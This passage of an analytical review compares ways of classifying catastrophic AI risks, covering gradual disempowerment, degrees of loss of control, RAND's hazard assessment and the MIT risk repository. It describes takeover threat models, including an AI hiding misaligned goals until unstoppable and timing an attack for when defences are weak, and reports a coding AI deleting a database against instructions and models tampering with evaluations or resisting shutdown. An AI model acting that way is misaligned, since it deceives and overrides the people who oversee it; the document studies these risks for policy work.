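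An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after its ingredients:

- **Manipulation**: personalised propaganda and convincing fakes make rational public debate almost impossible.
- **Insecurity**: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks.
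- **Surveillance and erosion of trust**: people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.
- **Economic destabilisation**: automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
- **Rights infringement**: AI systems profile people unfairly, and nobody answers for it.

Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. They no longer trust official information, which hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

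Whether many smaller harms could add up to an irreversible one depends on how strongly they reinforce one another. As an invented example, suppose society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of suffering a shock it could not recover from. If each of the five harms adds another 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises to 0.6 per cent a year, or about 11 per cent over twenty years. If each harm doubles the chance instead, it rises to 3.2 per cent, or about 48 per cent over twenty years. Kasirzadeh argues that such harms reinforce one another but does not measure the effect, and proposes computer simulations to test the idea.

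She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Like Liu and colleagues, she replies that the modern world is far more connected. This connectedness explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The story leaves survivors with wrecked institutions and several wars, but gives no particular reason why their descendants could never rebuild.

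The distinction still has practical uses. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development against decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. Against accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She also hopes to end the quarrel over whether existential risk and ethical harms are separate concerns. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said his worries about existential risk "are different" from the ethical concerns of fellow researcher Timnit Gebru. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru worries about could be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

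### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger. It requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor any plot by AI systems. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them:

| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
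|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | AI does the work, so people have less to spend |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas whether or not people benefit |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and machines do the policing |

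Competition drives the change, because a company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Parents and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

Some evidence supports the political part of the argument. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, because they depend less on their taxes. Even dictators have needed soldiers willing to obey, and soldiers have sometimes refused, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

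Kulveit and colleagues think a government's efforts to correct the economic harm from AI could also weaken people's influence over the state. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on those payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century. If output grew tenfold while their share fell to 6 per cent, their total wages would stay the same, but they would be relatively disempowered because the rest of the economy would have far more money to influence what gets produced. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until those wages bought only a third as many necessities, workers could struggle to meet their basic needs, which would make their disempowerment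 absolute.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's contain only feedback that makes things worse. In both, society does little to stop its slide towards disaster, whereas in history people have organised, resisted and changed course. The expectation of very powerful AI might also cause upheaval before any such AI exists, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or jump.

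This is a good objection to the claim that the process would be smooth, but a weaker one to the predicted outcome. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those who resist will lose out to those who do not, and that an AI-equipped state could stop protests before they grew. But the second reply applies only late in the process. While companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, a general strike would hurt them both. However, people have the least reason to strike early on, when the economy is booming and most of them still have jobs.

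### Degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dispute over definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In one incident, an AI coding system deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. This arguably met the European definition but not the report's, because people easily regained control.

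To find out what researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They judged these by two criteria. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. The criteria give three degrees:

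| Degree | What happens | Boundary | Scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain | Below about 1.4 billion dollars of damage | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | 4, all of them human extinction |

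The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least a billion dollars. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The deleted database falls well below it, so they call that case a deviation rather than a loss of control, though they say some deviations may be early warnings.

The degrees help officials avoid treating every misbehaving chatbot as an emergency. However, Stix and colleagues have not yet measured the two criteria separately. They could not estimate persistence on its own, so they used the same dollar figure for both criteria, which gives every scenario the same score on each. A brief but ruinous cyberattack would score as more persistent than a less costly one that nobody could stop.

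Money is also a poor measure of some losses. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". If they had included it, a world in which people had lost all influence while output soared might have shown no economic damage. Yet that world would have reached their upper boundary, which they describe as the point at which humanity completely loses control over its future.

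### Three endpoints and the links before them

Sienicki and Sienicki give disempowerment a place of its own. They classify AI catastrophes by three endpoints:

1. **Human extinction**, in the strict biological sense.
2. **Irreversible civilisational collapse**: people may survive, but they can never preserve or rebuild what a viable civilisation needs.
3. **Permanent human disempowerment**: people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction for good, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

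These endpoints depend on survival, capacity and agency, whereas Bostrom's outcome classes depend on technological maturity. The endpoints can overlap, since a small group of survivors might be unable to rebuild and also live under machine control.

Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain of events for endpoints that follow a catastrophe. An AI system, or someone using one, starts a hazardous process, which has serious effects. The effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, and the result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. People then fail to preserve or recover what they need, and the loss becomes permanent. The chain resembles the three defence layers of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, but it can end in something other than extinction.

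Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link needs separate evidence, because proof of one is often mistaken for proof of the rest. A laboratory test showing that a model can plan a cyberattack, for example, would support the start of the chain but not the claim that a blackout would spread. Network researchers' models of how failures pass between interdependent systems support the link about spreading, but don't show that survivors could never restore the power. Kasirzadeh's story has plenty of material for the early links but very little for the last.

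A sceptic could misuse the chain, though. Six links with an even chance each give a total of 1.6 per cent, and someone who split every link in two and again gave each part an even chance would get 0.02 per cent, although nothing in the world had changed. The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and a catastrophe may also arrive by another route. Sienicki and Sienicki attach no numbers to their chain. They do give a formula that keeps one alternative route in view:

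P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

C is the catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if it happens. Suppose C has a 10 per cent chance, Q is 95 per cent, and gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance. The catastrophe then contributes only 0.5 percentage points to the total risk of 2.5 per cent, so an analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss four-fifths of the risk.

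### Seven dimensions and a worked pathway

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes six risks along seven dimensions. Besides sudden and gradual loss of control, the six include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The two kinds of loss of control compare as follows:

| Dimension | Question | Sudden | Gradual |
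|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone intend the harm? | Variable | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Succeeds | Variable |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | How many agents cause it? | One | Many |
| Linearity | Is the causal path direct, or does it involve feedback? | Direct | Feedback |
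| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved? | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | Direct | Variable |

Some of these entries are doubtful. A superintelligence that killed everyone would almost certainly harm more people than those involved in building or using it. The paper's summary table also lists gradual loss of control as "competent" and "first-order", while the text has "variable" for both. None of the seven dimensions is speed, although the two risks are named for their difference in speed. They differ most clearly in the number of agents and the presence of feedback.

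The paper also traces a causal pathway for each risk. For gradual loss of control, it uses the account of the economy by Kulveit and colleagues. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. One can work this pathway by asking, as Sienicki and Sienicki would, what evidence each link needs, and then what might break it:

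| Link | Evidence it needs | What might break it |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes into wide use | Companies adopt it for whole jobs, not just odd tasks | Little, since people want the benefits |
| AI displaces workers | Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear | Subsidies for human work, paid for by taxes on AI revenue |
| People cannot afford necessities | Incomes fall behind the price of food and housing | A guaranteed income |
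| People lose their autonomy | Votes, strikes and boycotts stop having any effect | Legal rights to overrule AI decisions, and stronger democratic institutions |

Remedies for different links can conflict. A guaranteed income would break the third link, but it could strengthen the fourth by making people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. It would be safer if citizens had a right to the income that the government could not easily withdraw.

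In the much shorter pathway for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. The paper puts most of the protection against this before the hazard exists, for example by halting development when models come close to automating AI research. With gradual loss of control, most of the protection has to come afterwards, because few people would agree to ban a useful technology over its possible effect on wages.

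### One scale or two kinds

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats speed as a scale on which loss of control could be instantaneous or take years. That seems right as far as speed goes, since no natural boundary separates a takeover that lasts a month from one that lasts a year. But Kasirzadeh's distinction is mainly about causes. In her decisive cases a single AI system disrupts almost everything, while in her accumulative cases many systems each disrupt a part. The number of systems and the speed can vary independently:

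| | Hours or days | Years |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | A superintelligence seizes power | A system passes every safety test while slowly gaining influence |
| Many AI systems | Trading programs crash a market | Companies and governments gradually stop needing people |

A single case can involve both slow and fast change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* offers the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. The market fell within minutes, but traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms. Kasirzadeh's scenario similarly moves from a long decline to a sudden blackout. Only the account by Kulveit and colleagues can remain gradual throughout.

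Speed varies along a scale, while the difference between one cause and many is closer to a difference in kind. Combining the two distinctions has already caused some confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "decisive" and "accumulative" to divide systemic risks, which it defines as emerging from AI's integration into society. It puts misaligned systems in a separate category, so Kasirzadeh's leading example of a decisive risk, a single misaligned superintelligence, would not be among its decisive risks.

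Speed matters mostly relative to how quickly people can respond. Ten years is a long time for a software company but a short one for countries negotiating a treaty. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that AI progress can become dangerous without a sudden jump. If capabilities grow steadily and the means of controlling them grow more slowly, the gap still widens. A classification for policymakers could record the time available for a response instead of labelling a risk sudden or gradual.

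### Recognising disempowerment before it is complete

A slow process should give people more time to notice it, but they also have to know what to look for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go undetected until people have given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when it happened.

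Kulveit and colleagues suggest economic measures such as AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. In culture, one could track how much popular content people still create, and in politics, how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them.

All of these could rise without anyone being worse off. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis nine times out of ten may have lost control of the decision or may have a good assistant. Kulveit and colleagues list telling these cases apart as an unsolved problem, along with finding where the tipping points are.

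People's loss of influence to AI may have no tipping point. Suppose people have a 95 per cent chance of successfully reversing their dependence on AI if they try this year, and that the chance shrinks by a tenth every year they wait. After ten years it is about 33 per cent, and after thirty about 4 per cent, but the loss does not become permanent in any particular year. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good, since people might have little influence but still be able to recover it, or have a great deal but be about to lose it.

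Permanent disempowerment can therefore be recognised in advance only as a growing probability, and proof would come too late to prevent it. But people can directly check whether they are still able to reverse a particular arrangement. A tax office could run for a month without its AI systems, much as hospitals test their backup generators. This would show whether the staff could still manage without AI, and if they couldn't, the government would find out while it could still hire and train people to do the work.

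## Whether general schemes suit AI scenarios

Researchers built separate schemes for AI partly because they thought the general ones handled it badly. One way to check is to sort some AI scenarios with the general schemes. These three differ in who causes the harm, how fast it happens and whether anyone dies:

- **Takeover**: A company deploys an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and the system hides this until nobody can stop it. It then seizes control of computers, factories and weapons, and kills everyone so that nobody can interfere.
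- **Pathogen**: A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible uses an AI system to help it make a contagious pathogen. The group releases the pathogen, which spreads around the world and kills billions.
- **Disempowerment**: Over several decades, companies, governments and cultural institutions come to rely on AI instead of people, because those that do so outcompete the rest. People survive but permanently lose their influence over the future.

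### Sorting the three scenarios

A dagger (†) marks a placement that a scheme's creators made, for the same case or a very similar one. The other placements apply the scheme's definitions to cases its creators did not classify. "None" means no class fits.

| Scheme | Takeover | Pathogen | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Bang† | Bang†, crunch or none | Crunch, shriek, whimper or none |
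| Bostrom, 2013 | Human extinction or flawed realisation | Human extinction, permanent stagnation or none | Permanent stagnation, flawed realisation, subsequent ruination or none |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Unintended consequences† | Hostile acts† | Unintended consequences |
| Avin: critical system | Depends on how the AI attacks | Anatomical systems, among others | None |
| Avin: global spread | Digital replicators, human networks | Biological replicator, human networks | Human networks, cultural replicators |
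| Avin: failure of prevention | Developers misjudge the system, and tests miss the problem | AI safeguards and laboratory controls are too weak | Competitors cannot agree to hold back |
| Defence layers: origin | Unseen† or accident | Malicious† | Commons or latent |
| Defence layers: scaling | Leverage† | Cascading† | Cascading |
| Defence layers: endgame | Agency† | Vector† | None |
| Vulnerability approach: hazard | The AI system | The pathogen | Unclear |
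| Vulnerability approach: vulnerability | Weak oversight, and infrastructure that software can control | Lack of immunity, slow detection | Dependence on AI |
| Vulnerability approach: exposure | Everyone | Everyone who meets other people | Everyone who depends on the institutions |

In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, the class of an AI takeover that kills all humans depends on whether the AI system counts as part of "humanity" under his broad definition. If it does, and it later reaches technological maturity, the outcome could be a flawed realisation. If it does not, the outcome is human extinction.

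The pathogen kills billions of people but not necessarily everyone. If the survivors eventually rebuild, the pandemic is not an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom's classes don't cover it. If they never rebuild, it is a crunch, or permanent stagnation in his 2013 terms. Bostrom listed an engineered pathogen among the bangs, which are sudden extinctions, but extinction may be the least likely of the three outcomes, given the doubts reported in *Extinction of the human species*.

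Disempowerment could be a crunch, a shriek or a whimper, depending on whether people become posthuman and, if they do, whether they lose power before or after that. The 2013 classes divide it in much the same way. Disempowerment may also fit none of Bostrom's classes, because they depend on how much of value humanity achieves, not on who is in charge. If AI systems made every important decision and people flourished, he might not call it a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki would, because permanent disempowerment is one of their three endpoints.

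The pathogen fits the 2008 book's category of hostile acts if judged by the attackers' intent, but the company whose AI system helped them meant no harm. No chapter describes disempowerment. Hanson's chapter on social collapse, which is grouped with the unintended consequences, covers institutions that stop working, whereas under disempowerment institutions may work better than ever.

Avin and colleagues mention accidents with advanced AI, but none of their eight test scenarios is about one. The pathogen is easy to place because it damages the same systems as their laboratory leak and spreads in the same ways, so only the failures of prevention differ. The takeover is harder to place because an AI system could choose which critical system to attack, whereas an asteroid always threatens the food supply by blocking sunlight. An analyst therefore has to imagine the AI's attack before filling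 in the cell.

Disempowerment need not damage any critical system. One could stretch "in its current form" in Avin and colleagues' definition to include self-government, but their examples are things like food, health care and functioning organs, which could all work very well under disempowerment.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues label the takeover's origin "unseen", which fits if the developers have no idea that their system is dangerous. "Accident" fits better if the company knows about the danger and takes precautions, as many AI companies now say they do. The origin classes depend only on what people know and intend, so neither label reflects the AI system's goals. Disempowerment is a commons risk if companies and governments see it coming and a latent risk if they do not. It has no endgame class because those classes describe ways for everyone to die.

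The formula hazard × vulnerability × exposure leaves AI out of the pathogen scenario. In a blog post about this formula, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) says that the hazard is the virus, and that AI only makes creating one cheaper or more likely. In the disempowerment scenario, by contrast, the formula would count dependence on AI twice, because that dependence is both the vulnerability and the process that does the harm.

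### Different problems in the same class

The outcome schemes divide disempowerment into the most classes, but the divisions give little help to anyone trying to prevent it. For example, whether disempowerment counts as a crunch or a whimper depends on what technology people acquire along the way, but a government that wanted to keep people in charge of its tax office would do the same things in either case.

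The same schemes can class both the takeover and the pathogen as bangs, although preventing them requires different work. Better tests of an AI system's goals might stop the takeover but would not stop criminals from using a system that does exactly what they ask. The 2008 division separates the takeover from the pathogen but groups it with disempowerment under "unintended consequences", even though the takeover might last days, while disempowerment takes decades and may harm nobody physically.

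Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme separates the scenarios best, since all three differ in both origin and endgame. It classes both the pathogen and disempowerment as cascading, which is useful because early action would help most in both cases. A health agency can isolate the first patients, and a government can keep training its staff to work without AI before they forget how.

Most of the schemes do not record that an AI system might study people's defences and plan around them. "Agency" is the only entry for the takeover that refers to this ability, and it covers only the last phase. The other entries would be the same if a mindless process caused the same damage. Layered defence is suitable against an intelligent enemy, since the idea comes from military strategy, as an EA Forum article notes. The difficulty is estimating how likely the layers are to fail.

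Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the defences against a certain kind of disaster have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing together on an ordinary day. On one day in a hundred, when another crisis has overwhelmed governments, the chance is 50 per cent. An accident that happens at a random time gets through with a probability of

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

An AI system that could wait for a bad day and recognise it would have a 50 per cent chance, about 80 times higher. Halving the chance of failure on ordinary days would barely change that. Governments would have to prepare for the bad days, or find the system while it was waiting.

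Planning also affects which kinds of resilience help. *No Place to Hide?* finds that geographic isolation and self-sufficiency, especially in food, are among the most common sources of resilience across the hazards it covers. Those hazards include pandemics and large cyberattacks but not an AI takeover. Isolation might keep out a pathogen but, like a sealed refuge, would be much less useful against an enemy looking for survivors.

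The general schemes therefore fit the pathogen scenario well, except that they don't show AI was involved. They fit the takeover only partly, and disempowerment badly.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

Some of the doubtful cells reflect a disagreement about whether AI is a hazard, a tool, an agent or an amplifier. A hazard does the damage itself, a tool is something a person uses to do damage, an agent chooses its own actions, and an amplifier makes another hazard more likely or more harmful. These descriptions can overlap, but each suggests a different response. If AI is a tool, governments should watch the people who use it. If it is an amplifier, they should strengthen their defences against the hazards it amplifies. If it is an agent, they need ways to control the AI system.

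In 2022 the US Congress required an assessment of six threats and hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), follows this list but argues that AI is fundamentally different from the other five because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". It compares AI to petrol poured on a fire, because AI mainly worsens risks that people already create, either through malicious use or by influencing important systems in ways that conflict with human goals.

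Much of Willis and colleagues' chapter on AI is therefore about other hazards. They think nuclear war is least likely to start with an AI system launching weapons by itself, and much more likely to start with a leader ordering retaliation after a faulty system reports an attack that isn't happening. A leader might also strike first after overestimating AI's ability to find all the enemy's weapons. On pandemics, they think AI could spread dangerous knowledge to more people, but they stress that knowledge alone is not enough to make a weapon.

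They also discuss failures in the economy and in infrastructure. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a fault in its new software. AI could cause larger losses faster than people could reverse them. But Willis and colleagues think that whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend on how weak and connected the affected systems were, which is close to the vulnerability approach.

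However, Willis and colleagues treat AI as a hazard in its own right as well as an amplifier of others. Their hazard chart has one entry for AI's effects on existing risks and another for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a broadly capable system with the wrong goals. This split is sensible because the pathogen belongs under the first entry and the takeover under the second.

Their table of ways to reduce each risk is less consistent. For AI, they list nothing under reducing the severity of the effects, and they call response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible pathways are so uncertain. But if AI amplifies pandemics, the measures they list for pandemics, such as developing medical treatments faster, should also help against a pathogen made with AI. Their reason for leaving out recovery fits the takeover better, because nobody knows what people would be recovering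 from.

The argument about physical effects is also weaker than it looks. A totalitarian government has no inherent physical effect, since it acts through soldiers, police and officials, yet the 2008 book reasonably gives totalitarianism a chapter. An AI system that could direct machines or persuade people would similarly act through them.

Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within 30 years, and considered the likelihood over a century unknowable. They also asked what an AI system would have to do to cause a catastrophe, a fair question that many takeover stories answer vaguely. But their 30-year judgement dates from 2024, when their examples of large language models included GPT-4, and AI has advanced too far since then for that judgement to settle the matter.

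### The argument that AI changes existing risks

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) makes a broader case for treating AI as something that changes other risks. It draws on workshops and other meetings that more than 300 people attended, about AI's connections with biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. It uses a formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

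Threat covers the people or groups who might do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the harm that would follow. According to the Federation, AI can raise all three at once by making attackers more capable, making important systems harder to understand, and leaving less time to respond once something goes wrong.

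If AI raised each of the formula's three factors by half, the risk would rise to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times its original level. Someone who classified AI only under "threat" would expect a rise of just 50 per cent. The Federation warns against taking the formula literally, since attackers adapt to defences and the factors are not independent. The example is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

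The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), a short article about the project, states more simply that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". The Future of Life Institute, which funded the project and campaigns on the dangers of AI, holds a similar view. Its *AI Convergence* argues that AI is uniquely capable of amplifying the risks of other technologies, and that policymakers therefore need a new typology instead of examining each technology in isolation.

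Other organisations also describe AI mainly through its effects on other dangers. Stauffer and colleagues leave AI off their list of ten hazards and class it, like climate change, as a process that can create, modify or amplify hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) concentrates on AI in military decisions and describes its integration into nuclear command as the most serious long-term danger.

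"Amplifier" is slightly misleading, since AI can also reduce other risks. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares AI with solar flares, supervolcanoes and pandemics, and rates AI as probably the most dangerous of the four, but adds that AI might help prevent other catastrophes. Willis and colleagues also think AI could help detect asteroids and pandemics. A classification that listed AI only as a source of danger would omit these benefits.

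Benthall treats the virus, not AI, as the hazard. If it is possible to design a virus that could kill everyone, someone may eventually do it without AI. Benthall therefore recommends that governments invest in public health and hold anyone who creates such a virus liable, whatever tools they use. This is good advice, but it understates what AI might change. If AI brought the virus forward by ten years, researchers would have ten fewer years to develop defences. AI might also put the virus within reach of far more people, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example.

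The Federation allows that AI could create new risks as well as change existing ones. On what it calls the "normal technology" view, people remain the main source of threat and AI makes them more capable. On the "autonomous power" view, a weakness in the oversight of an AI system could turn the system itself into a threat. The vulnerability would then create the threat, so it would make little sense to multiply the two as separate factors. The Federation asks policymakers to state whether a proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems as the relevant actor. Answering that question immediately separates the pathogen scenario from the takeover scenario, which most of the general schemes do not do.

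### The case for a hazard of a new kind

Some researchers think a sufficiently autonomous AI system would itself be a hazard. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI separately from malicious use and large-scale social harm.

Their best argument is that such a system could switch from one method to another. Benthall says that if a rogue AI set off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard would be the weapons. That is true of the explosions, but getting rid of the weapons might only lead the system to try something else. Suppose it has five possible methods, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, and that it can try them all:

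chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

Suppose an AI system could try five independent methods of causing a catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), and making one method impossible would reduce it only to 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). If a hazard had only one method, the same work would eliminate the danger. The calculation assumes that the system can keep trying after a failure, though a failure would probably alert people to what it was doing. Even so, defences against particular weapons might not be enough, and controlling the system itself could be worth more.

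Another argument is that correcting an AI system may teach it to hide its flaws. Willis and colleagues cite research suggesting that retraining a flawed system can make the flaw even harder to detect. Bacteria also become resistant to antibiotics, but only because the drugs kill the non-resistant bacteria and the resistant ones multiply. An AI system that understood its situation, by contrast, could prepare for a test before anyone ran it.

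The Federation reports controlled experiments in which AI models tampered with their evaluations or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of the tests used artificial situations or instructions that may have encouraged the behaviour. The experiments are evidence that models can act this way, but weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted in ordinary use.

Human enemies can also plan, switch methods and deceive, so none of these abilities is new in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned about a combination of properties. AI systems could work in many fields, communicate quickly, use outside tools, carry out long sequences of actions and operate in many places at once. A terrorist group might have some of these abilities, but it could not copy its most capable member in large numbers.

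Treating AI as an agent also draws attention to its weaknesses. Benthall thinks the possibility that AI could dominate people is a reason to study what AI systems would depend on, including energy, components and funding. People could interrupt those supplies, an option they don't have with an asteroid. Some general tools are therefore worth keeping even for the takeover scenario, since an analyst could apply the vulnerability approach to the AI system as well as to its potential victims.

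Disempowerment does not fit either side's account well. The AI systems need not have goals of their own, so they need not be agents in the sense that matters for takeover, and there is no virus or weapon for them to amplify. The new element is AI's ability to replace people. Competition between companies and between states, which AI could be said to amplify, has existed for thousands of years without making people unnecessary.

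AI's role depends on the scenario. It is a tool and an amplifier in the pathogen scenario, an agent in the takeover, and a substitute for people in disempowerment. A general scheme could accommodate the takeover if it recorded whether a hazard can respond to defences and, if so, whether it adapts after they are in place, as bacteria do, or plans ahead. To cover disempowerment, it would also need an outcome for people's loss of influence. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which adapts established methods of risk assessment to AI instead of starting again.

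### What would settle the dispute

Separate AI classes are worth having if they lead people to better measures. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of officials the same scenarios and having one group plan with a general scheme and the other with an AI scheme. Judges could then compare the plans without knowing which group wrote which, and exercises could show whether the measures worked.

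Some evidence already suggests that the measures would differ. For AI, Willis and colleagues recommend human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after deployment, and keeping the ability to modify a system or return to an earlier version. The last of these has no equivalent for a volcano or a virus. But *Converging Risks* also recommends better public health plans and crisis communication, which would help in a pandemic whether or not AI had contributed to it. AI schemes may therefore add more to preventing a catastrophe than to responding to one, except where an AI system is actively working against the response.

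Surveys of experts could test more broadly whether loss of control needs its own class. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American specialists about ways to reduce the chance of catastrophes from AI, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A separate class would add little unless specialists favoured different measures for loss of control than for the other dangers. Even then, their opinions would not prove that the measures work.

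It would also help to know how AI systems behave when they have real opportunities to evade control. If systems in ordinary use often planned around safeguards without prompting, it would be hard to keep describing AI only as an amplifier. Years of good behaviour would support that description, but less strongly than a good record usually would, because a system waiting for an opportunity to evade control would also behave well.

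## Whether the categories are complete and consistently applied

An exercise comparing two schemes would show little if their categories left out important cases, or if two officials put the same case in different categories. Most of the evidence on both problems is about AI.

### How much a typical framework covers

The broadest check on completeness is *The AI risk repository*, a database compiled by Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. They tried to find every general classification of AI risks in English, then compared what each covered. Their 2024 search found 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising documents first. They stopped after a long run of irrelevant documents, leaving 9,343 unscreened. Forty-three documents qualified,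 21 from the search and the rest from reference lists and experts.

At one point the software ranked a paper the reviewers already knew was important several thousand places down the queue. A different model found it almost immediately. The reviewers noticed the problem only because they were expecting that paper, so others they had never heard of may still be missing.

Experts have suggested more documents since then. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risks, bringing the total to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The total counts entries in those documents, so the same risk can appear many times.

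Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy, which adapts Yampolskiy's table, has three questions:

| Question | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, people 38%, other 21% |
| Is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other about 30% |
| When does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

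The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. A typical framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains within these, while the narrowest covers one and the broadest 20. More than three-quarters of the frameworks cover some aspect of the safety of AI systems, but only 7 per cent include risks from many AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent include the welfare of AI systems. When the first version came out, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework left out about 30 per cent of the risks.

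Low coverage is not always a fault. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy of omnicide would score badly because it omits privacy, which it has no reason to include. The 24 subdomains are also an imperfect measure of coverage because they come from the same documents they are used to assess, so a danger that nobody had written about would be missing from both.

The repository also doesn't measure how likely or severe a risk is. A danger that 50 frameworks copied from one influential paper would have 50 entries, while a worse danger noticed last month might have one. The shares also depend on which documents are in the collection. In the first version, 51 per cent of the risks were attributed to AI systems and 34 per cent to people, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. AI's share has since fallen by nine percentage points, but this isn't evidence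 that AI systems have become safer.

### Scenarios outside the list

Another way to look for gaps is to ask specialists how much probability they would put on something that isn't listed. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did this with AI safety and governance researchers. They sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020 and got 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the one:

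- **Superintelligence**: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
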